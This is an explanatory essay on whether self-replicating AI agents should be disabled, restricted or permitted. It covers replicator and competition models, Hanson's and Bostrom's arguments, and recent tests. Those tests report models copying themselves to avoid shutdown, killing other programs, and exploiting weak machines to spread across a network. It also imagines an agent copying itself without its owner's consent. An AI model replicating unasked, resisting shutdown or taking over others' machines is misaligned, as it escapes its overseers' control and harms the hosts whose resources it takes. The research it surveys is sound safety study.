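# Whether self-replicating agents in a shared society should be restricted, disabled or permitted

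## What counts as a self-replicating agent, and what the three policies are

A self-replicating agent, or replicator, is an agent that makes a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. The agent may be a computer program that pursues tasks on its own or, in thought experiments, a person whose mind runs as software. The subject draws on automata theory, evolutionary biology and economics. It now matters in practice because programs built on large language models (AI systems trained on text, many of which can also operate a computer) can carry out the steps of copying. Where such agents share computing power, money and customers with people and other agents, someone has to decide whether to prevent, limit or allow the copying.

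In a harmless case of self-replication, a woman runs an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program, popular since early 2026, that lets a language model work through long tasks for its user. Before going to bed, she tells the agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent uses her cloud account to rent one, installs OpenClaw there, sends over the text files that hold its instructions, character and memory, and starts the program. By morning two instances are running, with the same character and memories up to the moment of copying. Either could set up a third as long as her account stays open.

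In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on self-replication tasks, using a definition strict enough to score. The copy must be running, so a backup on a disk does not count. It must be separate, so that it survives if the original stops. It must also have the same functionality as the original, including the ability to copy itself again, which rules out an agent that only installs a different model.

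In the overnight case, the owner ordered the copy and the agent made it. A host is the person, company or platform on whose machines an agent runs, and a host-made copy is one that the host, not the agent, decides to start. The second instance is therefore a host-made copy, even though a self-replicating agent produced it. Suppose the files also contained a standing aim to keep several instances running, and the next night the second instance rented a third server and started another copy there without asking. Only the agent chose to make that copy, and the owner may not learn of it until the bill arrives. In their main test, Pan and colleagues told the systems to replicate, as the owner did in the overnight case, but didn't tell them how. That is a fair way to measure ability, but a policy also has to consider who decides to make a copy.

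### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine replication long before anyone could try it on a computer network. In lectures of December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must hold a full plan of it, so one would expect every generation to be simpler than its maker. Living things plainly escape this. He imagined an automaton floating among loose parts and gave it four components:

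- a constructor, A, which builds any machine X when it receives a description of X, written φ(X), and uses up the description as it goes;
- a copier, B, which turns one description into two;
- a controller, C, which runs the copier, then the constructor, then ties the new machine to the spare description and releases the pair;
- the description itself.

Nothing in the design of A, B or C depends on what X is, so X can be the whole assembly A + B + C. The process then runs as follows:

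(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

In this version, the parent gives away its description and cannot reproduce again. The book's editor notes that if the copier makes three descriptions, the result is two complete machines.

The description is used in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without reading it. If the instructions had to cover everything the offspring receives, they would have to include a plan of themselves, and that plan would have to include another, without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, identify this double use as the step that avoids the paradox. They also note that biologists later found much the same arrangement in the cell, where ribosomes build, polymerase enzymes copy, and DNA serves as the description. Von Neumann asked why the copier should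 not skip the description and duplicate the working machine directly. The copier would have to probe each part, and the machine would react and change during the inspection, while a description would not.

The agent's text files serve as φ. The agent sends them to the server as plain data, and the model at the other end processes them as instructions. Much of the rest belongs to other people. A cloud company supplies the machine, a public site supplies OpenClaw, and an AI company supplies the model. Von Neumann assumed an unlimited stock of parts, but a real agent depends on suppliers who can refuse to provide them.

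Von Neumann added to the plan a device, D, that is unrelated to copying, so the automaton builds a D along with each copy of itself. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce, but a change in the description of D gives an automaton that makes a different by-product and passes the difference on. He proposed that self-replication should require this capacity for inherited change, since a growing crystal would otherwise qualify.

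For policy, it seems better to count agents that copy themselves exactly as replicators, but to distinguish them from agents that pass on variations to their copies. Exact copying may be enough to crowd others out. Inherited variation also brings selection, in which variants that leave more copies than their rivals spread, and after many generations the agents may behave in ways that no one chose. Agents made of text vary easily because their memories grow daily, they can edit their own instructions, and an altered file usually still runs.

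### Weights, agent files and personas

When people say an AI system copies itself, they may mean that it copies its weights, its agent files or its persona. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Agent files are the short texts that distinguish one agent from others on the same model. A persona is a character that a chatbot adopts in conversation, and it can be passed on as a piece of prose.

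| What is copied | Size | What the copy needs in order to run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About a terabyte for a model of 500 billion parameters | Hardware able to hold the model, software to serve it, an agent program |
| Agent files | About 50 kilobytes, more with a long history | An ordinary server, a public agent program, continuing access to a model |
| Persona | A prompt or a few pages | A person who pastes it into a chatbot and keeps the conversation going |

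At 10 megabits a second, the upload speed of a slow home connection, a megabyte of agent files takes about a second to send and a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days. Once the weights are in place, the copy no longer depends on the company that trained the model, whereas a copy of only the agent files still needs someone to serve the model and someone to pay for it. Pan and colleagues left out models that users can reach only through a company's servers, because the original and the replica would both stop if the company shut the server down.

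Their strict reading would not count the overnight case as self-replication. That seems too narrow for a question about shared resources, since a hundred agent-file copies compete for customers and money whether or not each has its own model. Biology also offers a precedent for a broader reading. Richard Dawkins, who introduced the word "replicator", took genes as his main example, and genes copy themselves only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out. A replicator that depends on outside machinery is still a replicator, though it is easier to control. An agent is less dependent if it can switch to a freely downloadable model on rented hardware.

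Personas are harder to classify. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds of social-media accounts and described characters, mostly arising in ChatGPT 4o, that users spread in two forms. "Seeds" are prompts meant to call up a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" are files that define one particular character so that it can resume, sometimes on another company's model. The chatbot itself often seems to have suggested this. A persona that spreads only through people falls outside the definition, because a person has to choose each time to post, paste and continue, and the agent does not control that choice. A gene also relies on something else to copy it, but an enzyme makes no such choice. The persona is still a replicator in Dawkins's broader sense, which covers anything that is copied.

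### Four test cases

Many websites run on cloud services that add instances when traffic rises and remove them when it falls. These instances are host-made copies, because a scheduler starts them under a rule the customer set and no instance brings about another. If the customer handed the account to an agent and let it decide when to start more copies of itself, that agent would be a replicator, even on the same machines.

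A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine across a network, easily passes the copying test because each copy carries the routine that makes the next. A worm may not count as an agent, since it follows a fixed routine, but it still affects a shared network as a replicator does. Most practical experience with software replicators comes from worms, including some that were meant to be helpful.

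An ordinary franchise restaurant does not count as a self-replicating agent. Head office or an investor decides to open the next one, and the restaurant has no power to open others, so it fails the requirement that a copy can make further copies. The copying is also inexact. Miller and Drexler (1988) remark in *Comparative Ecology* that management skills and organisational patterns are hard to pass on without large changes. Software can be copied without such changes, which is one reason the growth of firms may be a poor guide to the growth of agents.

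The last case is an emulated person, a human mind running as software, who forks by starting a second copy of herself. She meets every part of the definition. If her employer starts the copy instead, the copy is host-made. The term "replicator" describes what an agent does and doesn't settle its moral standing, so a rule that seems routine for a worm may be very serious for her.

### What agents share, and how to count them

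A lineage is an agent and all copies descended from it. A kind is a set of agents similar enough in design and behaviour for an observer to group them when comparing shares of a population. Two strangers who each start an agent from the same published files create two lineages of one kind, and a single lineage may come to contain several kinds if its files gradually change. Responsibility tends to follow lineages, because someone started each of them, while crowding is assessed by kind.

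A shared society consists of agents, human or artificial, that draw on the same limited resources and live under common rules. They share computing power, money, customers, attention, votes and reputation, and copying affects these differently. A server that one copy occupies is unavailable to others, and a reader can spend an hour of attention only once. Many copies that trade under one name can share a reputation until one of them cheats and damages it. Under equal voting, each new copy gets a new vote. Miller and Drexler observed that a rule of "one object, one vote" among programs would immediately lead to the creation of vast numbers of objects with no other use.

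Displacement occurs when one kind of agent multiplies and thereby reduces other kinds' share of resources, work or influence. It can happen without any agent disappearing. If a society has two kinds of agent, with ten of each, and one kind multiplies to ninety, the other drops from half of the population to a tenth.

### Disable, restrict, permit

Disabling replication means preventing all self-replication or removing existing replicators. Restricting it means allowing self-replication within limits on the number of copies, how fast they appear, where they may run, or what they may inherit. Permitting it means allowing self-replication under the rules that apply to every agent, with no special limit on copying.

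A rule is compatible with permission if it would apply equally to an agent that never copies itself. A charge for computing time meets this test because everyone pays it, but a charge on each new copy is a restriction. Shutting down one lineage for fraud is also compatible with permission if the law would shut down any fraudulent agent. Shutting down every lineage because it can copy itself is disabling. A licence for replicators is a restriction, however generous its terms. A well-behaved replicator, one that copies itself only where it is accepted, keeps to its limits and does useful work for others, could exist under restriction or permission.

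In 1999–2000 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, drew up guidelines for an earlier technology, machines at molecular scale. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, list the provisions. The guidelines limit range by requiring that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They limit inheritance by discouraging evolution within a replicating system, and they suggest designs that depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature. Freitas and Merkle go further and argue that medical devices inside the body should not self-replicate at all, since a factory can make them and a doctor can put them in. They also point out that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years, from livestock to the microbes that make beer.

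### How the rules of an environment select replicators

All three policies concern copying, but a society's other rules matter at least as much because they determine which replicators do well. Miller and Drexler argued this by comparing several "ecosystems", their word for any set of evolving, interacting entities under a framework of rules. For each, they looked for the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals cannot invade once it dominates.

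Miller and Drexler's simplest example is a contest between programs organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Two programs meet repeatedly, and each time both choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner gets nothing. In their simulation, points determined how many copies each strategy had in the next generation. Unconditional defectors spread quickly among unconditional cooperators, ran short of cooperators to exploit, and then died out against "tit for tat", which cooperates first and afterwards repeats its partner's last move. The defectors' success depended on which strategies they met and whether their partners could retaliate in later meetings.

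They extended the comparison to larger systems. In nature, one creature can seize another's body and energy, so selection favours teeth and armour, and trees put growth into trunks to shade their neighbours. In an idealised market, no one can take another's property or forge a seller's name, so the stable strategy is to be "productive and wary". Software is closer to nature in one respect, since a successful program could own money, buy processing power and copy itself, whereas in a human economy the profit from a good business idea goes to the people who hold it.

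Douglas Lenat's AI program EURISKO shows how a bad rule can reward the wrong thing. Its heuristics competed for computing time based on scores for how interesting they were, and some heuristics could assign those scores. One got the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others had judged interesting. To prevent this, Lenat protected certain rules from change. Miller and Drexler instead proposed a currency that no program could create for itself, so that a ring of programs rating one another highly would run out of money unless someone outside the ring paid for its work.

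It is uncertain how far this applies to present agents. Miller and Drexler called many of their points hypotheses to be tested, and they assumed a market where programs cannot steal. The open internet does not guarantee this, and they conceded that even their ideal market leaves fraud and monopoly unsolved. They were also reassured that programs are not hurt when they go broke, but an emulated person would be. Still, the same ability to copy can favour a parasite in one setting and a supplier in another, so a society that permits self-replicating agents relies much more on its ordinary rules on property, identity and fraud than one that bans them.

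## How one kind of agent can displace others by copying itself

Rules on property and fraud may stop a program that spreads by stealing or cheating. They do nothing about an honest agent that crowds out its rivals while doing good work. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Copying is cheap and fast.
2. The resources that agents need, such as server space and customers' money, are limited.
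3. One kind of agent gets more copies out of each unit of those resources than its rivals do.
4. Nothing checks its growth.

If all four hold, that kind's share rises in every period until the others are marginal. The first premise is easy to accept for agents made of text files, especially compared with human workers, who take decades to raise and train. The third could hold, for example, because a kind needs less memory, earns more per hour and spends the extra on copies, or has a standing aim to copy itself when its rivals have none.

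One kind of agent can displace another without being hostile to it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and different variants propagate at different rates. Two peaceful kinds of agent can meet all three. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the stronger claim that competition will probably favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. That claim is about how selection changes behaviour, but displacement can occur without any such change.

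### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, has a standard equation for changes in share:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is kind i's share of the population, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The kind's fitness, fᵢ, is its average growth rate per member, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, with each kind weighted by its share. A kind gains share whenever its fitness is above average, and it gains faster when it already has more members to copy. It can lose share while its numbers grow, if the whole population grows faster.

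Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that a strategy can spread through learning, imitation or infection as well as inheritance, so the equation is not limited to biology.

Suppose 1,000 server slots come up for renewal every period, and hosts allot them in proportion to the number of copies each kind of agent offers. Kind A holds 10 slots and kind B holds 990. B offers one copy for each slot it holds, and A offers 1.1. In the first period, A offers 11 copies and B offers 990, so A gets 11/1,001 of the slots, or 10.99 on average. Each period multiplies the expected ratio of A to B by about 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two kinds are equal when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 periods. A reaches 99% of the slots after about 48 more.

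| Periods | A's slots | B's slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 |
| 12 | 31 | 969 |
| 24 | 90 | 910 |
| 48 | 495 | 505 |
| 72 | 906 | 94 |
| 96 | 990 | 10 |

A gains 21 slots in the first 12 periods, which an observer could easily miss. It gains about 405 between periods 24 and 48. If a period is a day, A goes from 1% to half of the slots in seven weeks.

The size of the advantage matters much more than the starting number. If A began with one slot instead of ten, it would need about 24 more periods to reach half the slots. If it began with ten slots but had a 1% advantage instead of 10%, it would need about 460 periods in all.

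The example's weakest assumption is that A's advantage is constant. In many settings, a kind's fitness depends on how common it already is. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, unless the two kinds always do equally well, there are then three possible outcomes: one kind takes over from any starting mix, the two settle into a stable mixture, or the winner depends on whether A's starting share is above or below some threshold.

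A stable mixture arises if A's advantage shrinks as A spreads. For example, the first copies might take the customers they suit best, so later ones have to look for work elsewhere. If the advantage starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point for every three points of share that A gains, it reaches zero when A holds 30%. A then stops growing at 300 slots, and falls back if an accident pushes it higher. In Miller and Drexler's simulation, the defectors' advantage also shrank as they spread, but they died out.

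If one kind of agent's advantage grows with its share of the population, there is a threshold share it must reach before it can displace others. For example, agents that trade well only with their own kind may struggle when there are ten of them but be hard to displace when there are six hundred.

With three kinds of agent, there may be no winner. Hofbauer and Sigmund discuss a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each kind beats one rival and loses to the other. Depending on the payoffs, the population settles into a mixture, cycles indefinitely, or swings more and more widely, with each kind in turn coming closer to dying out. Real populations are finite, so a large enough swing would eliminate one kind.

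### When two kinds can coexist

In the replicator equation, all the detail of how kinds compete is hidden inside f. Ecologists use a model that brings more of it into view, the Lotka–Volterra competition model. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population*, use it in this form, with N₁ and N₂ written here for the numbers of each kind:

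dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The carrying capacity K₁ is the population that kind 1 would reach if it were alone, and the rate r₁ sets how quickly it gets there. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one member of kind 2 holds back kind 1, compared with one more member of kind 1. When a₁₂ is 0, the two kinds occupy separate niches and don't affect each other, and when it is 1, a member of kind 2 holds back kind 1 as much as another member of kind 1 would.

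The two kinds coexist stably if a₁₂K₂ < K₁ and a₂₁K₁ < K₂. When the carrying capacities are equal, both coefficients must be below 1, so each kind limits itself more than it limits the other. These inequalities test whether a few members of one kind would increase in a population made up almost entirely of the other. *Plant-soil feedbacks promote coexistence and resilience in multi-species communities* applies this invasion test to plants. If each kind can invade the other, neither can drive the other out.

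Suppose the available machines could support 1,100 copies of kind A or 1,000 copies of kind B, because A uses less memory. A does bookkeeping and B does translation, so they compete for servers but not for customers, and both overlap coefficients are 0.5. The populations then settle at 800 copies of A and 600 of B. A's efficiency reduces B's population but doesn't eliminate it. A would eliminate B only if the overlap rose above 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. If both kinds did translation and the overlap were 0.95, B would disappear.

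The rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the condition for coexistence. In this model, a kind that copies itself faster reaches its limit sooner, but its final share depends on how many copies the resources support and how far the niches overlap. This seriously qualifies the third premise, though it depends on how the model treats births and deaths. *Modeling the Effects of Temperature and Resource Quality*, a study of two competing mosquito species, counts births and deaths separately, and there having more births or fewer deaths does help a species compete. If the niches differ enough, then as one species' advantage increases, it goes from being excluded, to coexisting with the other, to excluding it. If the niches don't differ enough, the outcome switches directly from one exclusion to the other, at a point that depends on the starting numbers.

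Niches may not give much protection in a society of software agents. Unlike a mosquito, an agent built on a general-purpose language model may be able to take up a new kind of work, such as bookkeeping, as soon as someone edits its instructions. An overlap of 0.5 between two kinds of agent may then rise. Niches seem likely to last longer where something other than skill separates the kinds, such as a licence, private data, or customers who want to deal with a person.

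Chance can also remove a kind that has no disadvantage. Badali and Zilman add random births and deaths to the model and calculate how long two equally matched kinds last together. If there is any real difference between their niches, the expected time before one dies out grows exponentially with the carrying capacity, so both kinds last a very long time in large populations. If the niches are identical, nothing pulls the two populations back towards a balance, and the expected time before one kind takes over by chance grows only as a power of the capacity.

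### Hanson's wage argument

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied similar reasoning to pay. He imagined that emulated people, whom he called uploads, arrive before anyone can write an equally intelligent program. Someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy starts in debt for its hardware, provided its wages would cover the loan. She decides about each further copy in the same way, so she stops only when pay for contract lawyers has fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

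Wages fall even if other lawyers refuse to be copied on such terms. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing lawyers, enough that they can't collude. Pay then drops close to the lowest wage any of them will accept, and copies of that person make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Many earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before.

In an example with invented numbers, a thousand human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend $100 million a year on contract work whatever the price. Running one more copy costs $20,000 a year: $15,000 for hardware and power, $3,000 to repay the loan that created it, and $2,000 for the copy to spend. The first copy can earn almost $80,000 more than it costs. With 2,000 lawyers at work, including copies, pay falls to $50,000, and another copy still earns about $30,000 more than it costs. Copying stops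 at 5,000 lawyers, when pay falls to the $20,000 cost of running a copy. If the human lawyers won't work for that, all 5,000 are copies.

| Group | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Get 1,000 lawyer-years for $100 million | Get 5,000 lawyer-years for $100 million |
| Human lawyers | Earn $100 million in total | Earn nothing from this trade |
| Suppliers of hardware and power | Earn nothing from this trade | Take in $75 million |
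| Lenders | Earn nothing from this trade | Receive $15 million |
| Copies | Don't exist | Have $10 million to spend, or $2,000 each |

Clients gain most. They save $80 million on the work they already bought, and they get about $81 million of further benefit from work that wasn't worth buying at the old price. If the displaced lawyers find other jobs at $60,000, they lose $40 million in total, so the gains are about four times the losses. That matches Hanson's general claim that total wealth rises while wages fall. But the $60,000 jobs may not last. Hanson expected copies to train for any trade that paid more than their minimum income plus the cost of learning it.

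How much of their $75 million suppliers keep depends on what is scarce. If many firms can make the hardware, competition will reduce their profit, and more of the gain will go to the owners of things that are hard to make more of. The economist Anton Korinek's JVI slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), list land, energy and raw materials among these, and count computing power and robots as reproducible.

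Hanson saw limits to the process. Workers learn most of their job from colleagues, which takes time, and a large family of copies may think too much alike for creative trades. But he thought many standardised workers might have an advantage in trades such as contract law, where they could build a shared reputation. A family might also agree to make fewer copies to keep prices up. In the example, a family that stopped at 2,500 would earn $40,000 per copy, but only until someone outside the family started copying too.

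He also argued that emulated people who made copies just because they liked having them would become more numerous for a while, but would later lose out in both wealth and population to those whose copies earned the highest return. An agent that merely has an urge to replicate may therefore threaten others less than one whose copies cover their own costs, at least where copies have to do so.

Hanson argued that the copies' poverty need not be bad from their own point of view, since they chose to have many poorer copies instead of one rich one. Hal Finney objected in *Upload Economics* (2000), a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, that each decision to copy lowers the wages of other copies, so their combined choices may lead to an outcome they don't prefer. In the example, increasing the number of lawyers from 4,000 to 5,000 lowers the pay of each of the first 4,000 by $5,000 a year. Clients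 gain that $20 million, so society doesn't lose it, but Finney's objection still applies to the copies, since each may accept its own terms and still wish that all of them had stopped copying earlier.

Hanson developed the scenario in a later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. He told Gizmodo, in *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, that one could train a single em as a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. The argument applies to present agents even without a whole human mind, provided that a copy can do the work and someone is willing to pay its running costs. An agent that has no life to make worth living needs no income beyond those costs.

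### Comparative advantage and growing resources

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell, because trade depends on comparative advantage. Suppose a person can write one report or one translation in an hour, and an agent can write ten reports or five translations. The agent is faster at both, but it gives up two reports for each translation it writes, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person translates, the agent writes reports, and they exchange each translation for between one and two reports.

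In the American Enterprise Institute interview *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek answers that the theory of comparative advantage shows trade can benefit both sides, but doesn't show that people can live on the proceeds. If another copy of an agent costs $1 an hour to run, it can sell translations at 20 cents each. A person who produces one translation an hour then can't earn more than 20 cents an hour, even though they still have a comparative advantage.

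A shortage of computing power could raise that ceiling. If an hour of an agent's time cost $100 as a result, the person could earn up to $20 an hour translating. Limited resources, the second premise of the displacement argument, would then protect human wages, but only while the shortage was in computing power and not in what people need to live. A person who earns $20 an hour is no better off if copies have bid up the price of electricity and land to match. Korinek has also described a scenario in which intelligent machines or enhanced humans take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence, according to the Darden School of Business in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*.

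Agents may also be unable to do some work, and people's wages can then rise because agents make that work more productive. Hanson modelled this case in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, machines at first take only the few jobs they do best, and human wages rise with machine productivity. Later, machines take most jobs, and wages can fall. So rising wages early on are weak evidence that displacement won't follow.

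Under the replicator equation, A's share rises in the same way whether the pool of resources is fixed or growing, but growth changes how many slots B has. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, treats intelligent machines as a resource that an economy could accumulate without bounds. If the total keeps growing, A can gain slots without B losing any.

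If the pool of 1,000 slots grows by 5% a period and A's advantage stays at 10%, B's holding rises from 990 slots to about 5,250 after 48 periods, then falls to about 1,130 after 96 and about 120 after 144. For a long time, B would have good reason to think that growth had solved the problem. B's holding keeps rising in the long run only if the pool grows by more than 10% a period, and even then its share shrinks towards zero. A small share of a huge pool may be plenty to live on, but it won't give B much influence over how the society is run.

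### Property rights and slow copiers

The server example assumes that hosts can reassign every slot in every period. If B owned its 990 slots and didn't sell or rent them, A could never hold more than ten, however fast it copied itself. If B rented them to A, B's share of the population would collapse while its income rose.

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes robots dominating the world and people losing the ability to earn wages. The economist Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2016) that the people in this scenario own the capital, so robots would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Hanson had argued in 1994 that people with diversified assets could stop working and still get richer. He preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the tax proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose.

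Property protects people in proportion to how much of it they have. If one of the displaced lawyers takes a job at $60,000, they need another $40,000 a year to be no worse off, which would require $800,000 in assets at a 5% return. Many workers have little to sell except their labour. Hanson suggested they might exchange part of their future wages for shares in advance, but this would work only if buyers didn't already expect those wages to fall.

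Owners' share of total wealth can also shrink slowly, even if no one takes their property. An owner who reinvests everything in a broad fund keeps pace with the economy, but one who spends part of the return falls behind any lineage that spends less. The arithmetic is the same as for server slots. If people's wealth grows at 3% a year and a lineage's at 5%, a lineage that starts with 1% of the total needs about 240 years to reach half. This could happen much faster in Hanson's emulated economy, which he told Gizmodo might double every month. If a lineage's wealth grew 10% relative to people's each month, it would go from 1% of the total to half in four years.

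All this assumes that the legal system keeps enforcing the owners' claims, even against a large majority of copies that might be able to outvote the owners. Hanson thought the risk of a revolt was lowest if emulated people lived, traded and borrowed alongside everyone else, because groups closely integrated into a society rarely rise against it. He supports this with loose analogies, such as that short people don't rise up against tall ones. The analogies seem reasonable, but they come from societies in which no group can multiply a thousandfold in a year.

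### Bostrom's argument for coordinated control

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would survive such competition. He argued that evolution could continue to produce complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything we care about. People often assume that evolution tends to make life more valuable as well as more complex.

He described two ways this might happen. In one, emulated minds replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules that work better, until the economy is full of efficient computation and there may be no one left who experiences anything. In the other, minds remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, because those that play, socialise or enjoy art do less well. Humans have these pleasures because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least didn't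 hinder them much, but they may not help in a new environment.

One kind of agent could displace another with only a small advantage. Suppose two kinds earn the same income and turn whatever they don't spend into copies. If one spends 9% of its income on friendship and leisure and the other spends nothing, the other makes about 10% more copies each period. If it started as 1% of the population, it would make up half after 48 periods. Hanson similarly expected emulated people to drop any "frills" that didn't contribute to long-term productivity.

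Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of agent do well. He thought this would need a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government. Without such coordination, a country that discouraged the most competitive agents would lose ground to one that didn't, and an individual who refused to compete would leave fewer descendants.

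Bostrom offered this as a possibility, not a forecast. It would happen only if competition were intense and prolonged, and if valued activities used more resources than they brought in. Some of these activities may bring in enough to sustain themselves, because customers may prefer to deal with agents that have interests and friendships, and rest may make a mind more productive.

Global control also seems less necessary where resources can't move. If a country with a tenth of the world's servers permits unlimited copying and the rest keep the copies out, the copies can fill only that tenth. The border protects agents in other countries as a separate niche would. This protection fails if the permissive country uses its growing wealth to buy resources abroad, or if copying goes on in secret, which Hanson thought possible even under a world government. A singleton would also bring its own danger,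 because no rival could correct it if it chose the wrong things to protect.

Hanson and Bostrom largely agree on the mechanism but differ more on how to judge the result. Hanson thought a large population of copies living in poverty could be a good outcome if they valued their lives, and he argued against delaying the transition because he expected a later one to be more sudden and more unequal. Bostrom worried that the survivors' lives might have no value, however many survivors there were.

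### When the newcomers serve others better

The argument shows at most that displacement will occur, which people often welcome. If A and B are bookkeeping programs and customers choose A because it makes fewer mistakes, few people would want to protect B's market share. B has no welfare to lose, as far as anyone knows, and its owner took a business risk. Stopping A because it copies itself would deprive customers of the better service.

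The lawyers' case is harder because the losers are people. The total gain of $161 million could fully compensate them, but nothing in the market makes the winners pay. Whether displacement leaves people better off therefore depends at least as much on taxes and ownership as on copying. Hanson admitted that political systems have often failed to arrange such compensation.

In the replicator equation, f is only a rate of increase. A high f is some evidence that agents are useful if they pay for their slots with money from satisfied customers. But if the slots are free, or someone else pays for them, an agent can have a high f and be of no use to anyone.

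Even a useful kind of agent can create a risk that no customer takes into account. When it runs on 990 of 1,000 slots, a single fault in its design can stop almost everything at once, and few alternatives remain to replace it. Each customer who switched from B to A made a sensible choice, but none had a reason to pay to keep B available. The society can benefit from B keeping a share of the slots even if B is the worse product.

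## What AI agents can copy today, and how they treat others in a shared environment

The displacement argument starts from the premise that copying is fast and takes few resources, which hardly needs testing for agents made of text files. Researchers have mostly tested harder tasks, such as copying a whole model or getting onto someone else's machine, and they have nearly always told the agent to do it. There is therefore far more evidence on whether agents can copy themselves than on whether they would choose to or would crowd out others. An agent that can copy itself on request may never do so unasked, and even if it does, it may leave plenty of room for others.

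### Copying on instruction

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely downloadable models, each with about 70 billion parameters, could set up working copies of themselves. Over ten trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The researchers gave each model a program for operating a computer and instructed it to replicate. In one scenario, the model had to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, it had to copy itself and tell the copy to make another.

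The agents did little more than copy files, start them and deal with errors. They often killed other programs that got in the way, and they rebooted the system to clear hardware errors. This harms nobody on an isolated test machine, but on a shared one they would be killing someone else's programs.

Pan and colleagues, from the same university, found in 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate. One used a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a personal computer.

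Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a less alarming conclusion that year. They built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights off the system that stores them, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many tasks and were improving rapidly, but didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. This is compatible with the Fudan result, because the Fudan models already had their own weights and a computer to work on, so they succeeded mainly in the third area.

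An agent can also do well on separate steps but have a low success rate overall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a test in which an agent found weaknesses in its surroundings about 80% of the time and exploited them about 53% of the time. It then copied itself in 88% of cases, using ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

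### Copying onto other people's machines

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, placed models on a closed network and told them to find a weakness in another computer and copy themselves onto it. The best success rate had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model each reached 33%.

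Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reported that the successful models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT-5.4 can't have done this, because their makers keep the weights on their own servers. These closed models installed an open model, which anyone can download, and that isn't self-replication on Pan and colleagues' strict definition. The Qwen model could copy itself, so its 33% is better evidence of self-replication than the 81%.

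The targets were also deliberately weak. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who took no part in the study, thought it was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. But he compared such test environments to "soft jelly", and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought an intruder would be easy to notice if it sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it took over a machine. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agreed, and one of them was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

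The objection that models are too large to copy easily is strong for the largest models and weaker for small ones. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, uploading 100 gigabytes takes about 22 hours, while uploading a small model compressed to five gigabytes takes a little over an hour. An agent may not need to upload the model at all, since it can have the new machine download an open model from a public site.

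### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

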